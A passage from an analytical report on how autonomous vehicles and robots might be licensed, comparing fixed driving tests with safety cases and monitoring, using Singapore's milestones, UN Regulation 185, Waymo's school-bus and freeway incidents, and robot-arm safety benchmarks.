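To check that the test works with real vehicles, Liu's team tried part of it on a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. They used two scenarios that Autoware had failed in simulation: a car turning left across the Tesla's path and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The team used a dummy car and a dummy child, each on a motorised platform low enough for a car to drive over without harm. They attached only a precise satellite positioning receiver to the Tesla, so that the platforms could start moving when the gap and speed matched the test case.

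The Tesla normally drove at 20 mph on that stretch of track, and the team generated the test cases for that speed. The team ran five cases of each scenario, with at least one at every risk level, and the Tesla passed all ten.

That is good evidence that an outside tester can examine a commercial car without the manufacturer's help, but much weaker evidence about the car itself. Twelve of the 14 scenarios remain untested, including the one with the oncoming car that Autoware always hit. Even in the left-turn scenario, a car with Autoware's 63% pass rate would pass five randomly chosen cases about 10% of the time. The pedestrian result is more informative, since a car with Autoware's 21% pass rate would almost never pass five. Liu and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration, not a licence, and regulators should treat it the same way.

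### Singapore's gates

Singapore already requires a driving test for autonomous vehicles. According to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (2018), a vehicle had to perform basic manoeuvres and stop safely for an obstacle on a closed track before it could enter a public trial area. The authority ran the assessment jointly with the Traffic Police.

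The first test is now called Milestone 1. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes a vehicle taking it on a circuit at Nanyang Technological University. The vehicle encountered a person on a zebra crossing, a dummy that stepped out elsewhere and another dummy standing in the middle of the road. These situations closely resemble Liu's pedestrian scenarios.

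Milestone 1 is only the first gate. The Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles* page describes two routes to driverless service. A model that has already worked elsewhere for at least a year must:

1. pass Milestone 1 on the closed track;
2. give a demonstration on its intended site;
3. satisfy a review of the operator's documents and processes;
4. show that staff can manage it remotely;
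5. complete a period of assessment on its real route with an operator on board, ready to intervene.

A less mature model also starts with Milestone 1. Before it can drive in heavy traffic or at complex junctions, it must pass Milestone 2, which adds harder track manoeuvres, simulation, a document review and a road test. It then needs a good record over a fixed period before it can join the first route.

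Engineers at the test centre think of the milestones as gates between increasingly difficult trials. In *Main Challenges in Deploying Autonomous Fleets*, de Boer compares two versions of stopping for an obstacle, both marked with a distance of 2 metres. In the Milestone 1 version, the vehicle brakes when it detects the obstacle. In the Milestone 2 version, it first slows as a driver would by lifting off the accelerator, which gives it more time to respond and lets it brake more gently. A regulator can therefore require the same manoeuvre at both milestones and expect better driving at the second.

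Vehicles that pass receive a licence similar to the restricted one that Sivak and Schoettle proposed. According to the trade publication ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, it specifies the permitted area, trial hours, allowed weather and requirements for the safety driver. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the transport company ComfortDelGro was preparing to test five shuttles on public roads after its first vehicles had passed Milestone 1.

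The Singapore authority's public description gives no pass mark, so it is unclear whether an all-must-pass rule applies within each test. De Boer explains that each test produces a report with a recommendation, which is one of several criteria the authority uses for its decision. An all-must-pass rule does apply across the steps, since a vehicle that fails on the track can't make up for it with strong paperwork. Within a single step, officials may have more discretion than Liu's rule would allow.

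The results so far are only weak evidence for or against the system. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that 30 approved vehicles gave 35,600 passenger rides without an injury. But they travelled only 189,300 km (about 118,000 miles). At the human rate in Waymo's US benchmark, drivers would average less than half an injury crash over that distance, so we would expect ordinary drivers to have none either. Lim's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026) reports that the authority listed seven incidents between July and early December and considered two of them breaches of traffic rules.

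In November 2026 the authority also told the ride-hailing company Grab to pause some testing after a vehicle trying out a new route had a near miss with a schoolgirl (CNA, *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss*, 2026). The vehicle had presumably already stopped for a pedestrian on the test centre's track, since every autonomous vehicle must go through the centre before using Singapore's roads.

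### A test for robots on footpaths

Singapore also tests delivery robots and other small vehicles that share paths with pedestrians. Its test, T1, is closer than any car test to what a warehouse or household robot would need. The law bans these path vehicles from public paths, and the Land Transport Authority's *Application Form for the Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) on Public Paths* requires a pass in T1 before an exemption can be considered.

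The applicant first submits an analysis of the hazards at the trial site and a measure to address each one. In the test that follows, the robot must keep to its programmed path, turn left and right, obey a speed limit and deal safely with fixed and moving obstacles. It must not roll away on a slope. If it loses its connection to the remote control, it must either stop or alert the operator, who must be able to regain control. The operator must have at least two ways to stop the robot, including a physical button on the machine.

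A robot that passes the test gets only limited rights. A robot without passengers may travel at no more than 5 km/h, roughly walking pace, and a safety operator must stay close to it and watch it at all times.

As with Milestone 1, outsiders can't tell exactly how strict the test is. Applicants can comment on the form beside any item they can't meet, which suggests that officials may sometimes accept an explanation. The detailed requirements are in a separate document, and applicants must sign an undertaking to keep confidential test documents secret under the Official Secrets Act. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a robot for the exact test, but it also makes it impossible for the public to judge what a pass shows. The authority could publish the list of manoeuvres and the pass rule but keep the individual test cases secret, much as learner drivers know what they can fail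 for but not what traffic they will meet.

### Writing a suite for a warehouse robot

A regulator could extend the same approach to a warehouse robot that has an arm and moves around among people. The test suite below is an illustration, not an existing standard. Each row lists a hazard, the behaviour to test for it, the range of conditions to test and a reason to fail the robot.

| Hazard | Required behaviour | What the tester varies | The robot fails if |
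|---|---|---|---|
| A hand reaches into the arm's path | Stop before contact | Distance, hand speed, gloves, lighting | The moving arm touches the hand |
| Someone steps out from behind a shelf | Stop or steer away | Distance, walking speed, height | It touches the person |
| A heavy box starts to slip | Keep hold of it or lower it | Weight, friction, height | The box falls |
| The robot loses its connection | Stop and alert an operator | The moment in the task | It carries on working |
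| The robot halts on a ramp | Stay still | Slope, load | It rolls |
| Nothing is wrong | Finish the job at a normal pace | Objects, layout | It refuses or takes twice as long as usual |

The last row is there because a robot that never moved would pass most of the others. New Zealand's driving test for people similarly penalises inaction, and sitting still for five seconds at a green light for no good reason is a critical error.

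To turn the first row into a set of test cases, the tester can borrow Liu's method and calculate how hard the arm would have to brake. Suppose the arm moves towards the hand at *v* metres per second, the hand moves towards the arm at *h*, and the robot takes *t* seconds to react. If the arm then brakes at *a*, it stops after *t* + *v*/*a* seconds. By then it has moved *vt* + *v*²/2*a* metres, and the hand has moved *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*). To avoid contact, those two distances must add up to no more than *d*, the distance at which the hand comes into view. The minimum braking is therefore:

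*a* = (*v*²/2 + *hv*) / (*d* − (*v* + *h*)*t*)

With an arm speed of 0.5 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the required braking in m/s² is:

| Hand speed | Hand appears at 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.74 | 1.39 | 2.50 | 4.17 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.09 | 2.19 | 4.38 | 8.75 |

Suppose the regulator decides that an arm of this size should be able to brake at 4 m/s². The test can then fairly require nine of the 12 cases at this speed, and the other three are impossible. The regulator has to set the braking figure for all robots of a given type, because if each manufacturer supplied its own, a robot with poor brakes would face an easier test.

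The examiner in a human driving test could leave out the impossible cases, but hands do sometimes appear 30 cm away in a warehouse, so the suite has to account for them. Halving the arm's speed to 0.25 m/s lowers the hardest case from 8.75 to 3.25 m/s² and makes all 12 cases feasible. The manufacturer could therefore choose between a licence to run at full speed only where a barrier or the layout ensures that hands come into view early enough, and a licence to run at half speed anywhere in the warehouse.

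The tester would run each of the 12 cases five times with a dummy hand, changing the glove, the sleeve and the lighting between runs. In some runs, the tester should tell the robot to hurry, because the robot in Choromanski and colleagues' safety tests touched a hand after being told to hurry. If the moving arm touches the dummy in any of the 60 runs, the robot fails the item and so doesn't get the licence. At five minutes a run, the item would take five hours.

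## The case for a safety argument and monitoring instead of a fixed test

Passing all 60 of those runs would show that the robot stops for one dummy hand at 12 combinations of distance and speed. The runs would not cover two people reaching in at once, a sleeve caught in the gripper or steam on the camera lens. A regulator could add a test for each of these, but someone in a real warehouse would eventually do something the tests didn't cover. Supporters of safety cases conclude that no list of tests can cover every situation a robot might meet, so they want regulators to audit the developer's whole argument that the robot is safe and keep monitoring the robot at work.

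How much a list can cover depends on how many kinds of danger there are. Suppose a self-driving car meets a situation it handles badly once every million miles on average, and its developer fixes every kind that turns up in 30 million miles of testing. If there are ten equally common kinds, each has a 95% chance of turning up, and the fixes remove about 95% of the danger. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the same testing turns up about 30 of them and the fixes remove about 0.03% of the danger, even though the failure rate before the fixes was the same.

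### One claim about a hand

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot claims that its arm will hit a hand less than once in 10 million working hours. The argument might have three steps (the numbers are invented):

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People reach into the arm's path twice an hour | Video from three warehouses |
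| The camera system misses 1 hand in 10,000 | Tests on recorded images |
| When the cameras miss a hand, a light curtain fails to stop the arm 1 time in 10,000 | Maintenance records and brake measurements |

A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when something breaks one of them. Multiplying the three numbers gives one strike in 50 million hours, well within the claim.

The multiplication is valid only if the cameras and the curtain fail independently. If dust disables both on 1 reach in 100,000, the arm hits a hand about once in 50,000 hours, 1,000 times as often as the maker argued. An auditor who reads the argument can spot the assumption and demand a test with dust, while 60 tests in a clean hall would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong.

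Monitoring can check the same numbers after the robots are deployed. If 1,000 of them each work 5,000 hours a year, the maker should expect the cameras to miss about 19 hands a week and the curtain to stop the arm nearly every time. If misses rise to 60 a week after the warehouses issue new gloves, the maker knows the safety argument no longer holds and can act before anyone gets hurt.

### UL 4600 and Koopman's objection to driving tests

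In 2020 the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous products, chiefly vehicles without a human driver. It lists topics that a safety case must address, along with hazards and reasoning errors that developers tend to overlook, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. It requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds, such as the weekly count of missed hands.

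Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that a driving test works largely because the candidate is human. A licensing office checks a learner's age as well as their driving, and a 16-year-old has had years to learn how children, dogs and ice behave. An examiner can therefore watch a learner handle a dozen situations and expect reasonable behaviour in thousands of others. Software that handles the same dozen may fail after a change that no person would notice. An examiner also learns little from a short drive about what the car does when a sensor breaks, or how carefully the company checks its next update.

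Sivak and Schoettle proposed adding items to the test to address part of this problem. Koopman thinks no list of items would ever be complete. He is right that passing a test can't be enough on its own, but failing one can be enough to reject a system. Autoware hit simulated pedestrians away from crosswalks so often that it is hard to imagine an argument that would make it acceptable on streets where people cross like that.

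### The UN rules of 24 June 2026

The UN body that writes international vehicle rules now favours the safety case. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which set out the same requirements under different treaties. They cover vehicles that do all of the driving within an operational design domain, including those in which a person must take over on request. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

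The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and acting on incidents. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, explains that the system must cover development, production and the vehicle's life on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) notes that the duties also affect suppliers and software developers.

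The manufacturer must then submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The driving requirements are broad. Sidley quotes one provision from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The regulation attaches no numerical performance requirements to this provision.

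Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulated results are only as reliable as the simulator, so a June amendment, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. The authority can also demand demonstrations or run its own confirmatory tests.

The drafting group's proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises, gives a better idea of how an assessor would work:

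- To judge whether the testing covers enough, the assessor can look at the driving environment, the car's skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A footnote concedes that none of these can document coverage on its own.
- The assessor can choose confirmatory tests by looking at the claims in the safety case, and can set them inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Tests outside it make sense because a car should notice when it has left.
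- If the car has a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system played a part, the manufacturer must provide evidence that it has dealt with the problem before approval.

Under Liu's licence test, by contrast, any collision means failure. The UN approach can get more information out of a crash, but it makes it easier to offer a plausible excuse.

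After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder and allow its driving system to be shut down remotely. The rules also assume that the software does not change how it drives by continuing to learn in the vehicle; otherwise, the car on the road would soon differ from the one in the safety case.

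### Where the rules apply

No country applies Regulation No. 185 yet. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) reported in June that the rules should enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so the earliest it could become binding is around the end of January 2027.

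| Where | Instrument | Legal effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea and other parties to the 1958 Agreement | UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | Awaiting the end of the objection period |
| US, Canada, China and other parties to the 1998 Agreement | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | None until a country writes it into its own law | Established on 24 June 2026 |
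| China | National standard GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory | Applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |

Some governments, including Japan, the EU and the UK, take part in both agreements. Twelve parties, including the US, China, the EU and Russia, voted for the global regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

China is combining the two approaches. Its representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026) lists both safety case assessment and conformity tests among the standard's methods. The standard also includes something close to a required manoeuvre. If a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a low-risk state and be able to change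 lanes to do so (GlobalAutoRegs). SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes the standard as a legally binding minimum for market access.

The EU's existing type-approval law for fully automated vehicles, from 2022, also combines both approaches. It requires a safety management system and in-use reporting, but it sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must consider (text on EUR-Lex).

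The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general vehicle standards, and NHTSA steps in mainly through defect investigations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should start a process to adopt some or all of the global regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds it can't. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

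The UN requirements would be difficult to adopt as a US vehicle safety standard because federal law requires such standards to be specific and objective, and "no unreasonable risk" is neither. NHTSA would probably have to add measurable requirements, which would make the standard more like a licence test. Congress could also change the law. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules. For now, the main federal tool specific to these vehicles is compulsory crash reporting, which NHTSA has applied to renew for three years with lighter requirements.

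### Robots in factories and homes

No comparable rule seems to exist for learned policies in factory robots, household robots or humanoids. The closest is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. This could cover a learned camera system that stops a robot arm when a person's hand is in the way, but it would not cover a learned policy that only moves boxes while a conventional light curtain stops the robot when needed.

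Factories have long relied on safeguards that are separate from the robot's policy, such as fences, light curtains and limits on force. These protect people whatever the policy does, so nobody has to prove much about the neural network. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but less well for a humanoid, which may fall on somebody if a safety circuit cuts its power.

Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes extending the safety case to such machines by replacing the operational design domain with a "site envelope", which also includes the work going on around the robot and the limits of its understanding. For example, a hospital delivery robot can be in a corridor on its map but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routines. A robot arm can also be outside its envelope when it is strong enough to lift an object but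 unable to tell that the object is prohibited.

Ando's overall score has critical gates for safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site envelope. If the evidence for any of these falls below a minimum, the shortfall caps or blocks the score, however well the robot does its tasks. This is an all-must-pass rule applied to kinds of evidence instead of manoeuvres. The score is still a proposal, and Ando sets out a fair test of it. If robots that score better at the start of a pilot don't need fewer human interventions or have fewer serious failures later, the scoring has to change.

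### When the developer writes the case

A developer that wants to sell a robot has every reason to find its own safety argument convincing, even if the argument misses a fatal danger. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. He also criticised the company that was supposed to check their work independently.

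Outside review is the obvious remedy, and under Regulation No. 185 an approval authority must assess the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. The objection is much stronger in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In comments to NHTSA on the global draft, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that under this system safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and called for independent assessment. The Nimrod inquiry suggests that even independent assessment works only if the reviewers look for reasons to reject the argument.

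Reviewers also need to see the machine move. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) does not think an audit is enough to show that a car follows a second country's traffic rules, and wants somebody to check by driving there. That seems right, because a document can show that a company loaded the French rules into its software, but not that the car gives way at a French junction.

### No pass mark and no league table

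Auditors have little guidance on where acceptable risk ends. The UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver is deliberately general. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the benchmark, and no approach would count as better than another. In April 2026 the European Commission also proposed guidance on tests of how a car responds when it can no longer drive normally. The Commission's new wording no longer refers to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios themselves, though two auditors could easily disagree about the same justification.

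Supporters can reply that a pass mark often only looks objective, since even an exact score such as Autoware's 69% depends on the choice of test cases. A safety case can also contain exact numbers, and the manufacturer has to defend each one. This reply is persuasive when the developer commits to its numbers in advance, as the warehouse robot's maker did with one strike in 10 million hours, but much less so when it picks the threshold after seeing the results. Regulators could therefore require every safety case to state its risk limit before testing begins. The drafting group has time to consider such changes, since it expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

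Making systems comparable is harder. One company may argue from 10 billion simulated miles and another from a backup braking system, so a city that reads both safety cases can't tell which robotaxi will injure fewer people. In-service data could help it compare them, but only if outsiders can see the data. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged. Regulators could publish the annual reports in a common format that includes this mileage.

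For robots, Ando suggests a standard card that lists the number of trials, the human interventions, the safety monitor in use and the conditions a robot can't handle. Developers could write "not measured" beside any item. Readers of the Mercedes-Benz result would have learned more even from those entries than from the 96% figure.

Monitoring also starts only once people are exposed to the machine. Near misses reduce this problem because they are more common than injuries. Grab's near miss with a schoolgirl led the Singapore authority to act before anyone was hurt. Such warnings still depend on luck, and the girl had not agreed to be part of the test.

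### A licence test inside the safety case

A licence test can be combined with a safety case if the test supports one claim in the case, for example that the robot stops for a hand whenever stopping is physically possible. The regulator would write the test, so the developer couldn't leave out manoeuvres its robot performs badly. Every company would take the same test, so outsiders would have at least one result to compare. Passing would be required for approval, but the developer would still have to defend the rest of the safety case, including the assumption about dust.

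Authorities could already do this in the UN's confirmatory tests, but the proposed guidance lets an assessor draw the scenarios from the developer's own safety case, so two companies may face different scenarios. A short compulsory list of scenarios would help, and it would probably be popular in the US, where 79% of adults in a Consumer Reports survey supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver does.

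The test can also show whether the rest of the evidence is trustworthy. Before the dummy-hand test, the warehouse robot's maker should have to predict from simulation how far from the hand the arm will stop in each of the 12 cases. Suppose the prediction for one case is 12 cm and the arm stops at 3 cm. The robot passes because it touched nothing, but the simulator was wrong by 9 cm, so the auditor has a reason to doubt every other claim that depends on the simulator.

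## Can a good average hide failure at a required task?

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet since September 2025 they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed roadworks. An examiner would fail a learner for either mistake. If a good average can hide failure at a required manoeuvre, it should be visible on real roads in these two situations.

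### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district then sent the agency a list of 19 illegal passes in Austin, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place to fix the problem. In one recording, the car drove past the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

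The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The company blamed a software fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. By 17 November it had updated every car, and on 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

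Two more passes followed in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate, gives a preliminary account of the first in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
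3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another car passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody crashed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and the other five were ordinary passenger cars.

### Closed freeways

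Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. By May 2026, its cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into roadworks in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) counts 13 such incidents. Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami that month (SFist, 2026), then recalled about 4,000 cars for a software fix. Freeway rides started to return on 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

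On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May.

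Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel (Sataua, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, 2026). To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timeline, and on 30 November the cars were still off the freeways (Planetizen, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026).

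### Nineteen passes out of how many?

These failures did not show up in Waymo's injury statistics. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November freeway incidents, and Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that nobody had been hurt at the school buses when the NTSB opened its investigation. The 82% figure could not have reflected the freeway failures, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. A fleet's average can therefore look excellent while the fleet keeps failing at something it must do.

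The cases don't show that the average was wrong, since it measures injuries and there were none. They also don't show that Waymo's cars handle school buses worse than people do, because the number of stopped buses the cars met is not public. The 19 passes would be a failure rate of 3.8% if the cars met 500 stopped buses in Austin that autumn, but 0.04% if they met 50,000.

Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's record at school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo maintains that its cars were better than people from the start. The raw counts aren't enough to show who is right. Counts from different cities also aren't comparable, because Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. NHTSA thought earlier incidents had probably gone unreported.

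Failures in a fleet can also come in clusters, which a rate per encounter would not show. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share software, so several can mishandle the same closure in the same way. That may be why three of them entered the same roadworks on Route 101.

### Would a driving test have caught it?

A licence test could have caught the software fault that Waymo found in the autumn, but only if it required the car to stay stopped until the bus switched off its signals. Some of the faulty cars stopped and then drove on, so an examiner who ended the test as soon as the car stopped would have passed them.

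The failure on 12 January would have been harder to catch. The car stopped correctly, ahead of everyone else, and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The driving software would probably have passed if tested alone. To find this weakness, an examiner would have to test the whole service, including remote staff who don't know which of their calls are part of the test. The examiner could also send a deliberately wrong answer to see whether a single "No" makes the car drive past flashing red lights.

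The test also has to include the right tasks. None of the 14 scenarios in Liu and colleagues' licence test involves a school bus, roadworks or a freeway, so a car could pass and still make every mistake described here. This supports the view that no list is complete, although a regulator who started from the traffic laws for human drivers would be unlikely to leave out school buses.

Koopman wants federal safety standards to test how cars handle school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. If a car passed such a test and then made the same mistake on the road, he argues, regulators would have a firmer basis for a recall. He also proposes a penalty points system like the one for human drivers, who would probably lose their licences after dozens of school bus violations. Points would help where a test doesn't, because they count violations by the whole service,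 including its remote staff, on real roads.

### Robot arms that succeed unsafely

For robot arms, the missing denominator is easy to get, because a simulator records every rollout. Fan and colleagues used two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on tabletops and one in kitchens. They left the tasks and the definition of success unchanged, then checked each rollout against a list of safety limits. A rollout counted as unsafe if, for example, the arm pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, pushed an object that wasn't part of the task more than 5 mm, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. The researchers dropped a limit when the task required breaking it, such as the tilt limit for putting a bottle in a wine rack.

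Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop rollouts, but each of them still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of rollouts. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Five of the policies show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Policy | Tasks | Succeeded | Stayed within every limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% |
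| MolmoAct2 | Tabletop | 97.9% | 80.9% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% |

GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than OpenVLA-7B but broke limits more often. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine kitchen policies but ranked sixth for safety.

A low success rate is still a warning about safety, although a high one offers little reassurance. Failed rollouts broke a limit 58% of the time, compared with 22% for successful ones. When Fan and colleagues compared pairs of policies on the same set of tasks, the more successful policy was also the safer one in roughly two thirds of the pairs. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark, likewise found that weaker models fail more dangerously than stronger ones.

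Separate safety scores can also help fix the problem. Fan and colleagues retrained one policy on 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each pairing a safe rollout with an unsafe one. On average over three training runs, the share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels alone could not have produced this gain in safety, because both rollouts in each pair had the same label.

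### How much depends on the limits?

Some violations of a force limit would hurt nobody. Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested two policies on turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. The first succeeded in 49 of 50 rollouts and the second in all 50. But in 42 of the first policy's successes and 47 of the second's, the robot pressed the stove's button with more than 140 newtons, a limit based on a standard for robots that work alongside people. When the researchers allowed the force to exceed 140 newtons as long as it stayed below 280 and dropped back within half a second, the number of violations fell to 15 and 12.

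Fan and colleagues found a similar problem in a kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to a counter. Every successful rollout by every policy broke a limit, which suggests that the task or the limit needs changing. The ranking of policies stayed fairly stable under moderately stricter or looser limits, so the comparisons between policies are more trustworthy than the absolute percentages. Simulated contact forces may also be inaccurate. In a small trial on a real arm, people watching the videos judged 4 of 26 successes unsafe.

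The definition of success can be just as unreliable. Mensah and Kress-Gazit looked at 47 rollouts that a benchmark had recorded as successes the moment a policy had two mugs in position on two plates. When they let the policy run for one more second, both mugs stayed in position throughout in only 16. In one case the robot was still holding a mug and lifted it off the plate again. The same kind of check would pass a car that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. The benchmark also failed another policy five times when both mugs were resting on their plates.

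### Putting safety into the score

One remedy is to count every unsafe rollout as a failure. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-Safety*, a set of 75 simulated tasks. In some, the arm must avoid a person's hand holding an object. In the 60 tasks that require movement, breaking any safety rule ends the rollout. The best policy succeeded in 51% to 59% of rollouts on these tasks, depending on the difficulty level. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded without a collision 87% of the time at the hardest level, so most of the tasks were possible.

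The stricter score still doesn't show how a policy fails. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on a table, one policy's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. If they ran their usual 150 rollouts per condition, collisions rose from about four to about nine, so part of the rise could be chance. Most failures involved no collision. Sometimes the arm ran out of time, got stuck or picked up the wrong bowl.

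In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) recorded success rates and many other measures for six trained policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks. The policy with the highest success rate on a task came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons (33%) on the other measures. A policy picked at random would come first in about 17%, so success is associated with doing well on the other measures, but only weakly.

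Many of the comparisons behind that 33% concern speed, path length or smoothness, so the figure doesn't measure danger. Two of the measures count collisions, one with the surroundings and one between the robot's own parts, and on these the most successful policy was best in 7 of 16 comparisons. Policies with similar success rates could still differ greatly in how often they collided. In block stacking, two policies had success rates of 4% and 6%, but one averaged 23.6 self-collisions per rollout and the other 2.0.

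A safety measure can also mislead when used alone, because a robot can't drop an object it hasn't picked up. In a task where one arm hands a cube to the other, the policy that never let an object slip also never succeeded, and on average it completed only 1% of the task.

### The cost of taking a safer fleet off the road

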